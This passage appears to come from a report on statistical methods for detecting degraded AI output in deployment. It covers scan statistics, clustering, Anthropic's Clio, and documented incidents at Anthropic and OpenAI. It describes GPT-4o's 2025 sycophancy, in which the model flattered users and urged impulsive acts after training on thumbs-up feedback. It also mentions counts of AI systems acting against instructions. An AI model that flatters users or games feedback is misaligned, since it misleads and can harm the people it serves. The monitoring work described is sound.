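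| Flagged | 19 | 22 | 18 | 31 | 33 | 30 | 21 | 18 |
| Standard deviations from 20 | −0.2 | +0.4 | −0.4 | +2.5 | +2.9 | +2.2 | +0.2 | −0.4 |

No single version reaches three standard deviations, so testing each one separately raises no alarm. Versions 4 to 6 together have 94 flagged conversations where 60 are expected, an excess of 4.4 standard deviations. But an engineer who combines those three versions after seeing the table has picked the worst-looking stretch, and on any day some stretch will look bad by chance.

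### The scan statistic

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they map disease, because an outbreak may not follow county lines. The biostatistician Martin Kulldorff developed the standard solution, the spatial scan statistic, in the 1990s. *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics* describes the usual procedure, in which the analyst draws circles of every size around every location, compares the events inside and outside each circle, and takes the circle with the highest score as the most likely cluster. For AI traffic, the circles can be replaced by runs of neighboring versions or hours.

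The score is a likelihood ratio. A window contains n conversations, c of them flagged, out of N conversations and C flagged ones overall. Let p = c/n be the rate inside, q = (C − c)/(N − n) the rate outside, and r = C/N the overall rate. The binomial version, as given in *Spatial scan statistics for matched case-control data*, is

likelihood ratio = [p^c (1 − p)^(n−c) × q^(C−c) (1 − q)^(N−n−C+c)] / [r^C (1 − r)^(N−C)]

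The top line is the probability of the data if the window has its own rate, and the bottom line is the probability if one rate applies everywhere. An analyst looking for excesses skips windows where p is not above q. Windows are usually limited to half of the population, which in the example allows 26 windows of one to four neighboring versions. The table gives the natural logarithm of the ratio for four of these windows.

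| Window | Flagged | Rate inside | Rate outside | Log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 5 | 33 of 10,000 | 0.33% | 0.23% | 1.8 |
| Versions 4–5 | 64 of 20,000 | 0.32% | 0.21% | 3.3 |
| Versions 4–6 | 94 of 30,000 | 0.31% | 0.20% | 5.2 |
| Versions 4–7 | 115 of 40,000 | 0.29% | 0.19% | 3.8 |

Versions 4–6 have the highest score of all 26 windows. The data are nearly 190 times as likely if those versions have their own rate than if all versions share one. In a window chosen in advance, chance would produce a score this high less than once in 1,000 tries, but this window was chosen because its score was the highest.

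To correct for searching many windows, the analyst can keep the total number of events fixed and scatter them at random over the whole area, as *A semiparametric cluster detection method* explains. Here, a computer would scatter the 192 flagged conversations over all 80,000, score the 26 windows again and record the highest score, repeating this, say, 999 times. If 11 of the shuffled datasets had a highest score of 5.2 or more, the p-value would be (11 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 1.2%. The p-value allows for the number of windows because every shuffled dataset goes through the same search as the real one.

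With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.1%, and stricter significance thresholds need many more shuffles. *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks* (2017) reports a shortcut: fit a Gumbel curve (a standard shape for the distribution of maximums) to a smaller number of shuffled scores. In some scenarios this gave the same power with a tenth as many shuffles. Small windows far outnumber large ones, so the highest shuffled score usually comes from a small window, which makes a broad, mild cluster harder to detect. *Optimal and fast detection of spatial clusters with scan statistics* (2010) proposes grouping windows by size and giving each group its own threshold.

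Shuffling conversations one by one assumes that they are independent. If one user in version 5 produced 15 of the 33 flagged conversations, the shuffle would scatter those 15 and make the real data look more unusual than they are. *An expectation-based space-time scan statistic for ZIP-distributed data* (2017) warns that p-values from simulation are miscalibrated on observational data, and that analysts typically need a much stricter cutoff to get the false-alarm rate they want. An operator can shuffle whole users instead, or compare today's highest score with the highest score on each of the past hundred normal days.

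#### Comparing with the rest or with the past

Kulldorff's method compares a window with the rest of the traffic on the same day, so it misses a fault that affects all the traffic equally. The alternative is to compare each window with its own baseline. If b is the expected number of flagged conversations in the window and c is larger than b, the score for Poisson counts is

log-likelihood ratio = c ln(c/b) − (c − b)

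When the expected count of 60 comes from the baseline, versions 4–6 score 8.2 instead of 5.2. The score is higher because the three faulty versions no longer raise the rate they are compared with. *New Insight of Spatial Scan Statistics via Regression Model* (2025) calls the approach that uses a baseline expectation-based and the other population-based.

The expectation-based scan can use the regression baselines from earlier sections, so that a segment with a normally high rate, such as companionship chats, is not reported as the most likely cluster every day. But any error in the baseline counts as evidence of a cluster. If a new classifier flagged 10% more outputs everywhere, the expectation-based scores would rise in every window, while the population-based scores would hardly change. Running both scans therefore separates a general rise from a local one.

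### Combinations of attributes

A fault may affect only one segment of usage, such as Spanish conversations on one server type in one version of the app. If there are five features with ten values each, and a segment may leave out any feature, there are 11⁵, or about 161,000, segments to test. If a segment may also include several values of a feature, such as Spanish and Thai together, there are about 10¹⁵.

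The expectation-based score allows a shortcut that makes this manageable. For a single feature, the best set of values always consists of those with the highest ratio of observed to expected counts. The computer sorts the values by that ratio and adds them one at a time:

| Languages in the set | Observed | Expected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 60 | 40 | 4.3 |
| Spanish, Thai | 73 | 50 | 4.6 |
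| Spanish, Thai, French | 117 | 90 | 3.7 |
| All four, with English | 307 | 290 | 0.5 |

Testing four sets gives the same answer as testing all 15 possible sets. With several features, the computer can find the best languages, then the best server types for those languages, and so on until the score stops rising. This may find a good combination instead of the best one, so people usually repeat the search from several starting points.

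The combination the search selects gives engineers a lead, but it often won't match the fault exactly. When a search covers thousands of segments, it can pick up an unrelated server type by chance or miss a language in which the fault produced only a few flags. Engineers can check the combination by testing it on the next day's data, which the search did not use.

### Outputs grouped by meaning

Every method so far counts outputs that something has already flagged. To find a failure that no rule or classifier covers, the operator has to group the outputs by meaning and look for groups that grow. The usual tool is an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that a model calculates from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The k-means algorithm then sorts the lists into k groups. It picks k center points, assigns each list to the nearest one, moves each center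 to the average of its lists, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023), most of whom worked for the monitoring software company Fiddler AI, built a monitor this way in *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*. They formed the groups from baseline texts only, assigned each new text to the nearest group, and summarized the change in the groups' shares as one number. They tested the monitor mainly by altering the mix of topics in public collections of newsgroup posts and online comments. Adding groups made it more sensitive, but the gains faded at 6 to 10 groups.

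A small number of groups is enough to notice a broad change of topic, but it would hide a rare failure. Suppose an operator samples 100,000 replies a day, and a new fault produces 50 bad ones that resemble each other. With ten equal groups, one grows from 10,000 to 10,050, an increase of half a standard deviation. With 1,000 groups, one grows from 100 to 150, an increase of five standard deviations. Testing each group's share against its own baseline is also better than relying on a single number for all groups, because engineers can't see from the single number which outputs to read.

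The groups have to stay fixed while the operator compares days. If the operator reruns k-means every morning, the boundaries move, and a group can grow because it has absorbed part of its neighbor. But when the groups are fixed, a new kind of output is assigned to the nearest old group, so the operator can also track how many outputs lie unusually far from every center. When there are many of these, the operator can define a new group from half of them and count how many of the other half fall into it, so that the group isn't tested on the data that suggested it.

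A new group may also reflect a new use of the system. If a company adds spreadsheet support, replies about spreadsheets will form a group that had no members the week before, and any test against a baseline of zero will raise an alarm. Grouping the requests as well as the replies helps to distinguish new usage from a fault. Suppose replies in which the chatbot claims that it cannot open a spreadsheet rise from 100 a day to 400. If requests with spreadsheets rose from 1,000 to 4,000, the rate is still 10% and the growth comes from usage. If requests stayed at 1,000, the rate rose from 10% to 40%, and engineers should look for a fault. As a second test, engineers can replay the new requests through the previous model if it is still available.

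A cluster's location and content can both be unknown, as when a new kind of bad answer appears in only one language. *Semantic Scan* (2016) handles this case in text streams by searching sets of locations and time periods for an unusual number of texts of one kind.

### Clio

The best-documented system that groups a chatbot's conversations by meaning is Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use Claude and now calls Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

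1. Clio takes a random sample of conversations, for example one million from a single week in October 2024.
2. It extracts "facets", or attributes, of each conversation. It counts the number of turns directly, while a small Claude model answers questions such as what task the user wants done, with instructions to leave out names and other private details.
3. It turns the answers to one question into embeddings and sorts them with k-means, often into thousands of groups, which Anthropic calls clusters.
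4. A larger Claude model writes a title and description for each cluster. It reads 50 summaries from inside the cluster and 50 of the closest ones outside it, so that the title captures what sets the cluster apart.
5. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad categories down to narrow ones.
6. Analysts browse the result on a map, where they can color the clusters by language, growth rate or the share of conversations that safety classifiers flagged.

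In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, Clio put 94% into the right one of 20 categories. It put 84% into the right category for a second set about harmful topics. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

#### What Clio found

Anthropic's safety staff used Clio to find abuse that no single conversation reveals. One cluster contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated operation, and Anthropic removed them. In another cluster, many accounts used the same complex prompt to obtain sexually explicit role-play. A search for identical text would have missed some of the prompts that Clio grouped together. Anthropic also ran Clio to look for unforeseen problems after releasing a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and before the 2024 US elections.

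For failure monitoring, the more useful result is where the safety classifiers made errors. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model score how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers flagged. The two measures mostly agreed (correlation 0.71). But the classifiers wrongly flagged many conversations about résumés, network programming and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play with sensitive themes.

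The chance that a classifier flags a conversation therefore depends heavily on the conversation's topic. The flagged rate could rise because a larger share of conversations are about Dungeons & Dragons, or stay flat while a problem with translations grows. The comparison relies on the model's concern scores, which are not always correct, although they tracked human scores fairly closely in a check of 200 conversations (rank correlation 0.84).

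Clio is less reliable for counting failures than for finding them. In a pilot in which three outside research groups designed studies with the tool, Anthropic (2026) found that a badly worded question could put conversations into categories that misrepresent them. Such errors are hard to catch because nobody reads the conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) adds that two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and recommends classifiers with fixed categories for measuring how common something is. If researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even where there is none, so the question needs a "nothing notable" option. The published accuracy figures come from questions about topics. The original study did not validate questions about the model's own behavior, which an operator would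 ask to find failures.

#### Minimum cluster sizes and privacy

Clio drops any cluster that has too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Anthropic publishes neither minimum. It also keeps the number of clusters, k, secret because knowing it would help abusers work out how much coordinated activity could go unnoticed. Its safety staff run Clio without the minimums, and a small number of authorized employees can trace those results to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio looks for patterns across many conversations and is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

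The evidence on how well the privacy protection works is mixed. Specialists at Imperial College London, invited by Anthropic, spent two weeks trying to re-identify users from the pilot's data and could not. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio with artificial medical conversations and found that private details could still reach the cluster descriptions. They argue that the audit does not rule out this kind of leak. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster because the auditors had linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

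Larger minimums make small failures harder to see. Suppose the minimum is 50 conversations in a sample of 250,000, the size of each study in the pilot. To form its own cluster, a failure then has to affect at least 0.02% of conversations, which is 200 a day on a service with 1,000,000 daily conversations. If the minimum rises to 500, the failure has to affect 2,000 a day. Below the minimum, a failure may vanish, or Clio may merge it with other small clusters under a description that fits none of them well. Formal privacy guarantees make small failures even harder to see, because they add random noise so that the published results barely depend on any one conversation. Annamalai and colleagues found that a system with such guarantees resisted their test better, but it also covers fewer topics, and rare failures are probably among the first to drop out. An operator can avoid part of this problem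 by keeping two systems, as Anthropic does, one with strict minimums for research and one with no minimums for a small team that investigates failures.

### The goblins

A cluster of unknown content can come to light through complaints that do not mention it, as happened at OpenAI. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, which led OpenAI to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins in the model's outputs asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI decided that the level was not alarming.

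A few months later, users and staff noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI's analysis led to the "Nerdy" personality, with its 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblins. Those two shares are enough to compare rates:

Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7 times the average rate

everything else: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.34 times the average rate

26.7 / 0.34 = about 78

A response from the Nerdy personality was thus about 78 times as likely to mention a goblin as any other response, if no response mentioned more than one. This ratio doesn't depend on total traffic, so growth in the number of users cannot explain it. The difference would be visible even in a small sample. Of 12 goblin mentions, about 8 would have come from Nerdy, compared with 0.3 if mentions were spread evenly across responses. A scan over personalities would have found the segment immediately, but only after someone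 had thought to count goblin mentions.

OpenAI argues that an internet trend would have spread more evenly. The argument is good but incomplete, because two other explanations fit the same numbers. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may ask more about fantasy games, which would be a mix shift. The instructions for that personality also told the model to undercut pretension "through playful use of language", and OpenAI accepts that this was part of the cause.

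The training data gave stronger evidence. OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not, which removes any difference in what users ask. One reward signal, a score that training teaches the model to increase, stood out. OpenAI had designed it to encourage the Nerdy personality, and it favored the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets examined. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that yields 76.2% is 21, with 16 in favor. Tossing a coin for each dataset would give 16 or more only about 1.3% of the time, so the preference is unlikely to be chance if the datasets are independent.

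The reward applied only to training with the Nerdy instructions, but goblins also appeared in other responses. OpenAI therefore tracked the words during training with and without those instructions. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both, though from a much lower level without the instructions. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred, and suggests a loop in which the model's own outputs became examples for later training. A search of the training examples for GPT-5.5 found many with goblins and gremlins. Further work added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the list of suspect words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

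Because of this transfer, removing the segment did not eliminate the problem. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's responses. But GPT-5.5, which had begun training before anyone found the cause, mentioned them more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never offered that personality. OpenAI removed the reward, filtered creature words out of the training data and, as a stopgap, told GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention them. An engineer who finds a failure concentrated in one segment should therefore also measure it in the rest of the traffic, where the rate may be low but rising.

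OpenAI's text does not give absolute rates, so a 175% rise could mean going from 4 responses in a million to 11 in a million, or from 4 in a thousand to 11 in a thousand. The text also gives no confidence intervals and does not mention an automatic alarm at any stage.

Grouping conversations by topic would probably not have caught the goblins any sooner, because they appeared as metaphors in answers on all sorts of subjects and a summary of the user's task would leave them out. To catch this kind of tic, an operator could count how often each word appears per response before and after every release, and test the words that rise most. With 50,000 words to compare, many would rise by chance or because of the news, and someone would still have to decide which increases are faults, as with "goblin", and which are not, as with "frog".

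## What have real episodes of degraded AI output shown?

OpenAI could count uses of the word "goblin" once someone thought to look for it. Most faults that AI companies have described publicly were harder to identify, because they made ordinary answers worse for a changing minority of users. Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of such episodes, and OpenAI has described similar trouble with ChatGPT and its coding tool.

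### Three overlapping faults in 2025

On August 5, 2025, Anthropic began mistakenly sending some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for an upcoming version that could read a million tokens at once. Short requests got worse answers on those servers. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first.

Two more faults appeared in late August. One was the configuration error that put Thai characters into English replies. The other appeared when new code for choosing the next token exposed an old fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for a particular chip. This fault sometimes made the model discard the most likely token. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the compiler fault until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause.

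On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over servers, sent many more requests to the wrong type of server. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Anthropic estimates that about 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message misrouted. Even at a rate of 0.8%, someone who makes 45 independent requests has a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted. The requests weren't independent, though, because follow-up messages tended to return to the same server. Some people therefore got many poor answers in a row while others noticed nothing, and their reports contradicted each other.

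Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the problems users had been reporting since early August, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The compiler fault was especially hard to find because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Complaints jumped on August 29, but the engineers did not immediately connect the jump with that day's load-balancing change. A method such as PELT can date a jump in complaints, but the date helps only if someone compares it with a list of changes that includes routine ones.

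Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one. It added a test for unexpected characters to its release process and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also promised better tools for tracing user reports.

### How a small segment disappears in the total

Anthropic did not publish failure rates, so assume that 2% of answers normally fail and that 10% failed on the wrong servers. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall rate becomes

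0.992 × 2% + 0.008 × 10% = 2.064%

To detect a change from rate p₁ to rate p₂, an operator needs to label roughly this many outputs in each of the two periods:

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

In the formula, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm and 1.28 to a 10% chance of missing the change. The table applies the formula to the shares Anthropic reported, including the peak of 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that also sells access to Claude.

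| Outputs labeled | Share affected | Rate during the fault | Labels needed per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Sonnet 4 traffic on Bedrock | 0.18% | 2.014% | 20 million |
| All Sonnet 4 traffic, early August | 0.8% | 2.064% | 1.02 million |
| All Sonnet 4 traffic, worst hour | 16% | 3.28% | 3,300 |
| Only the affected segment | 100% | 10% | 180 |

The last figure is a little low, because 180 normal outputs would contain only about four failures and the formula is rough for such small counts. An operator who tested 100 segments would also need a stricter threshold, which raises the figure to about 390. Even so, a few hundred labels in the right segment are as useful as a million in the aggregate.

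The number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the affected share, so detecting a fault that reaches half as many requests takes four times as many labels. Reviewers don't have to know in advance which segment is bad. If they label 22,500 outputs at random and record the server type and request length with each label, about 180 of the labels will come from the affected segment. The aggregate test needs 45 times as many labels in total.

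A classifier could label a million outputs without human effort, but the overall rate would still be a poor way to detect the fault. The rise from 2% to 2.064% is a relative increase of 3.2%. If the rate drifts by 3% of its usual value from day to day because users and tasks change, the fault looks like an ordinary fluctuation however much traffic the operator analyzes.

### Three product changes in 2026

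In spring 2026, the software around the model caused the degraded output. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes, none of which affected customers who used the models directly through the company's API, the interface for other companies' programs.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, the setting for how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Long thinking had sometimes made the program look frozen, and in internal tests, medium effort had appeared only slightly worse on most tasks. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people stayed on the default, and the company reversed the change on April 7. The decline was not a malfunction. Anthropic had measured the loss in its tests but underestimated how much users would mind it.

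A change on March 26 contained a bug. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, the program was supposed to clear Claude's older reasoning once to save time. Instead, it cleared it on every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. They also said their usage limits ran out too quickly, which Anthropic attributes to the same bug because the servers could no longer reuse stored work.

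The bug passed code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments masked the bug when engineers tried to reproduce it, and they took more than a week to find the cause. They fixed it on April 10. When Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 did not.

On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction limiting the length of Claude's messages to the system prompt. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They withdrew the instruction on April 20.

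A drop of that size is easy to miss. If a model passes 60% of the tasks in an evaluation and the new prompt lowers this to 57%, detecting the drop takes about 5,700 independent attempts with each version of the prompt, according to the formula above. Running the same tasks with both versions reduces the number, but a few hundred tasks would still usually be too few.

Anthropic began looking into complaints about Claude Code in early March but at first could not tell them from normal variation in feedback. Users often complain that a model has got worse even when no fault is confirmed. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* notes that users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber" in 2023, when OpenAI denied making significant changes to its models after release. In 2026, according to Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?*, some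 users suspected that Anthropic was saving money. A count of angry posts can therefore include reactions to such theories as well as reactions to a fault.

The dates of the three changes allow a test that complaint totals do not. None of the changes was active between April 10 and April 16, so among people who had installed the update, failures should have returned to normal for those six days and then risen again. Failures in sessions resumed after an hour's break should have jumped on March 26 and dropped on April 10, while other sessions should have shown no sudden change on those dates. Anthropic published no chart of these patterns, but an operator that logs the length of each pause could make one.

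Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code. It will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt. Changes that might make Claude less capable will get a waiting period and a gradual rollout, which also creates a control group. The company says specific, reproducible examples from users made the fixes possible.

### A failure that users liked

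Dilution did not keep OpenAI from detecting a problem with a GPT-4o update in April 2025, because the update reached everyone who used that model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, reinforced their anger and doubts, and urged them to act on impulse. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had seen enough to change the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

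Before release, the update did well in evaluations, and users seemed to like it in a small A/B test, which compares users of the new version with users of the old one. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its release process and decided to trust the users' reaction.

Random assignment removes differences in audience and timing, but it does not correct a misleading measure. The update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward in training, which OpenAI believes probably made the model more agreeable. The A/B test then judged the model partly by the same kind of feedback. Complaints might have fallen while the model got worse, which is consistent with Sharma and colleagues' finding that users rate some potentially harmful conversations more highly than average.

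OpenAI now includes sycophancy in its release evaluations. It has also committed to blocking launches over behavior problems, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good.

### Complaints without a single cause

OpenAI's Codex drew a growing number of complaints around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on September 15, 2025. Neither the team's own use nor its main product metrics showed a problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports the findings of a week-long, full-time investigation.

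The team changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace each report to the hardware that handled the conversation. It wanted enough reports to notice an anomaly in any single hardware configuration, which applies the segment search from the dilution example to complaints. Engineers also trained models to predict hourly user retention from the software version, operating system, time of day, server cluster, hardware and subscription type. Evaluations showed slightly worse performance on some older hardware, the retention analysis somewhat supported this, and the team removed the machines. Another bug made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer in less than 0.25% of sessions.

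Changes in how people used Codex may have caused part of the decline. When a conversation becomes too long for the model, Codex summarizes it and continues from the summary, a step called compaction. Evaluations confirmed that performance falls with each compaction in a session, and a growing share of sessions used it. This change in the mix of sessions raises the overall failure rate even if the software stays the same. People were also connecting Codex to more outside tools, while simpler setups did better in the team's evaluations.

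Tibo concludes that there was no single large cause, only shifts in behavior and several smaller faults. But an investigation like this can miss a fault that affects few people. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the outside developer johnzfitch, dates one such fault to a release of October 1, 2025, a month before the team published its findings. The developer says they reported it with a reproduction on January 8, 2026. The team had evaluated every release since an earlier one, so its evaluations would have included the faulty release. The account is self-published by the person who reported the fault, so it needs independent confirmation.

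### How long the faults lasted

The table gives the time from each fault's start to the first fix or reversal. Anthropic and OpenAI rarely say when they first confirmed a fault, so these times are upper limits on the detection delay. The fix for the misrouted requests did not reach all of Anthropic's own service until September 16.

| Fault | Start | Fix or reversal | Days | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
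| Claude, requests on wrong servers | Aug 5, 2025 | Sep 4 | 30 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, later up to 16% |
| Claude, stray characters | Aug 25, 2025 | Sep 2 | 8 | Some requests on Anthropic's own service |
| Claude, compiler fault | Aug 25–26, 2025 | Sep 4 and 12 | 9–18 | Haiku 3.5 and probably Opus 3 |
| Claude Code, lower default effort | Mar 4, 2026 | Apr 7 | 34 | Users who kept the default |
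| Claude Code, lost reasoning | Mar 26, 2026 | Apr 10 | 15 | Sessions resumed after an hour |
| Claude Code, length limits | Apr 16, 2026 | Apr 20 | 4 | Claude Code on three models |
| ChatGPT, sycophancy | Apr 24, 2025 | Apr 28 | 4 | All users of GPT-4o |

The two shortest episodes were abrupt changes with a wide reach. The longest was a deliberate trade-off that took time to reconsider, and the next longest began in a tiny segment. Seven cases from two companies are too few to establish a pattern, and the sample is skewed because companies have little reason to write about faults they caught before anyone complained.

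Faults that produce error messages get repaired much faster. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) announced at 10:34 UTC on November 27 that engineers had found the cause of a rise in errors, and at 10:40 that they had deployed a fix. The notice does not include the time the errors began. Such notices also do not always distinguish errors from bad answers. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), from October 27, initially stated only that the company was investigating a potential issue.

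*Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) calls the two kinds of fault loud and silent. One of its silent examples resembles Anthropic's lost reasoning. Two processes handle the same conversation at once, each saves its own copy of the history, and the later copy erases what the earlier one added. The model then answers without part of the conversation, though every request reports success. Pandey and Singh found the bug only because they were measuring how well a model kept to its assigned persona over a long exchange. Their catalog has only five cases, so it doesn't show how common silent faults are.

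### Fixed prompts on a schedule

An operator can send the system the same test prompts every hour or day and score the replies. Changes in what users ask then can't affect the scores, as in Tschisgale and Wulff's test of GPT-4o. The operator also chooses how many prompts to send, and comparing each prompt's scores over time cancels out differences in difficulty between prompts.

But dilution also affects a fixed set of prompts. If an operator sends 500 prompts a day, routing is random, and 0.8% of requests go to faulty servers, about four prompts will reach those servers. At the earlier rates, the expected number of failures rises only from 10 to 10.3. To avoid this dilution, the operator has to test each server type separately, as the Codex team did when it ran its evaluations on each type of hardware. Customers usually can't do this because they can't choose the server.

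Fixed prompts also miss faults that depend on how people use a product. Single-question tests never resume a session after an hour's break, so they would not have triggered the lost-reasoning bug. Tests sent to Anthropic's API would have missed the spring 2026 faults, because the changes were in Claude Code. Scoring answers for correctness would probably not have detected ChatGPT's flattery. Fixed prompts also become outdated and don't measure how many users a fault affects.

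Cost also limits testing by outsiders. According to Chauvin and colleagues, a project called DailyBench tested five models four times a day on a standard set of questions and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### Watching a model from outside

Newer methods take less effort because they test only whether the model's output has changed. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, had six models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, then measured features such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary. They could tell the models apart by comparing these features between two sets of texts with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

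A fault inside one model is harder to detect. If it affects 0.8% of texts, the gap between the two sets can't exceed 0.8 percentage points, even if every affected text is completely different. A gap that size is significant at the usual 5% level only with about 58,000 texts in each set. With 2,000 texts in each, the fault would have to affect more than 4% of them for the gap to be significant.

Two studies monitored live services. Chauvin and colleagues compared word probabilities, while the method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* needs only the replies. At temperature zero, a setting that makes a model choose its most likely next word, most prompts always get the same first word. For a few prompts, two words are almost tied, and a tiny change in the model breaks the tie. The method relies on these prompts, which the researchers find by sending many very short prompts three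 times each and keeping those that get different replies. They found at least one on 78% of 131 services.

| | Chauvin and colleagues | *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Word probabilities | Replies only |
| Live test | 189 services, hourly, over 4 months | 53 services, daily, 23 days |
| Changes found | 37, on 29 services | 8, on 8 services |
| Changes per service per year | 0.86 | About 2.4 |
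| Yearly cost of hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices | $0.14 | $2.20 |

The 2026 study monitored only inexpensive services for just over three weeks, so its higher rate of change may not be typical. The methods in the last two rows are far cheaper than older ones, which cost $146 a year for comparing whole replies and $332 for repeating a set of algebra questions. In tests on deliberately altered models, Chauvin and colleagues' method could detect a single step of additional training.

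Neither study could measure its false-alarm rate on live services, because only the providers know when they changed something. Chauvin and colleagues made about 375,000 hourly comparisons, so a threshold of three standard deviations would have produced around 500 false alarms by chance if the comparisons had been independent and normally distributed. They set the threshold at 12 and also required a minimum absolute change. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two would not share details. At least one detected change looked superficial, because the words had changed while their probabilities had not.

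The later study sends each of five nearly tied prompts three times a day. If the two words are equally likely, all three replies to a prompt will match by chance a quarter of the time, which can look like a broken tie. This would happen for all five prompts on the same day only about once in 1,000 days, and the researchers counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. One of the eight changes matches a public announcement that the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model about twice the size.

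These probes would probably have missed the start of Anthropic's routing error. When 0.8% of requests were misrouted, a test sent once an hour would have been misrouted about once every five days, too rarely to shift a 24-request average for long. Anthropic was not among the ten providers in the 2025 study, so there is no direct evidence of how the method would have performed in the worst days of August.

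## What can outsiders infer from public incident reports?

Outsiders depend mostly on public collections of incidents for evidence of actual harm, and the totals in these collections are rising fast. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). The Loss of Control Observatory, a British project that collects cases of AI systems acting against instructions, counted 158 in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). Dalmacija Danas' *AI sve češće ignorira naredbe i zaobilazi zaštitu* (2026) reports that the Observatory relies largely on what users choose to post on the social network X, so the count could rise just because people talk more about such cases.

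### What the databases count

AIAAIC is a collection similar to the AI Incident Database, but it also accepts controversies. On May 5, 2024, the AI Incident Database held 657 entries and AIAAIC held 905, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). Anyone can submit an entry to either, and editors review it before publication. Submissions are voluntary and unrewarded.

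Most entries in the AI Incident Database start as news stories, so the database includes an event only if a journalist covers it and someone submits the story. As in the formula for flagged outputs, the expected count is a product, here of use, the rate of harm, the chance of coverage and the chance of submission. If each of these four factors grew by about 12%, the count would rise by 55%, as it did from 233 to 362. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told TIME that the rise partly reflects greater media scrutiny and that the news covers only a fraction of the harm people experience (Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*).

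The number of events under one incident number also varies. An incident number groups all the news reports about an event, and it can also cover many similar events, which *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) calls variants. Booth cites an estimate that xAI's Grok was at one point producing 6,700 sexualized images an hour. A database could reasonably list all of them under one number and a single car crash under another. Counting news reports instead would be worse. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) notes that the incidents with the most reports tend to be the more damaging or sensational ones.

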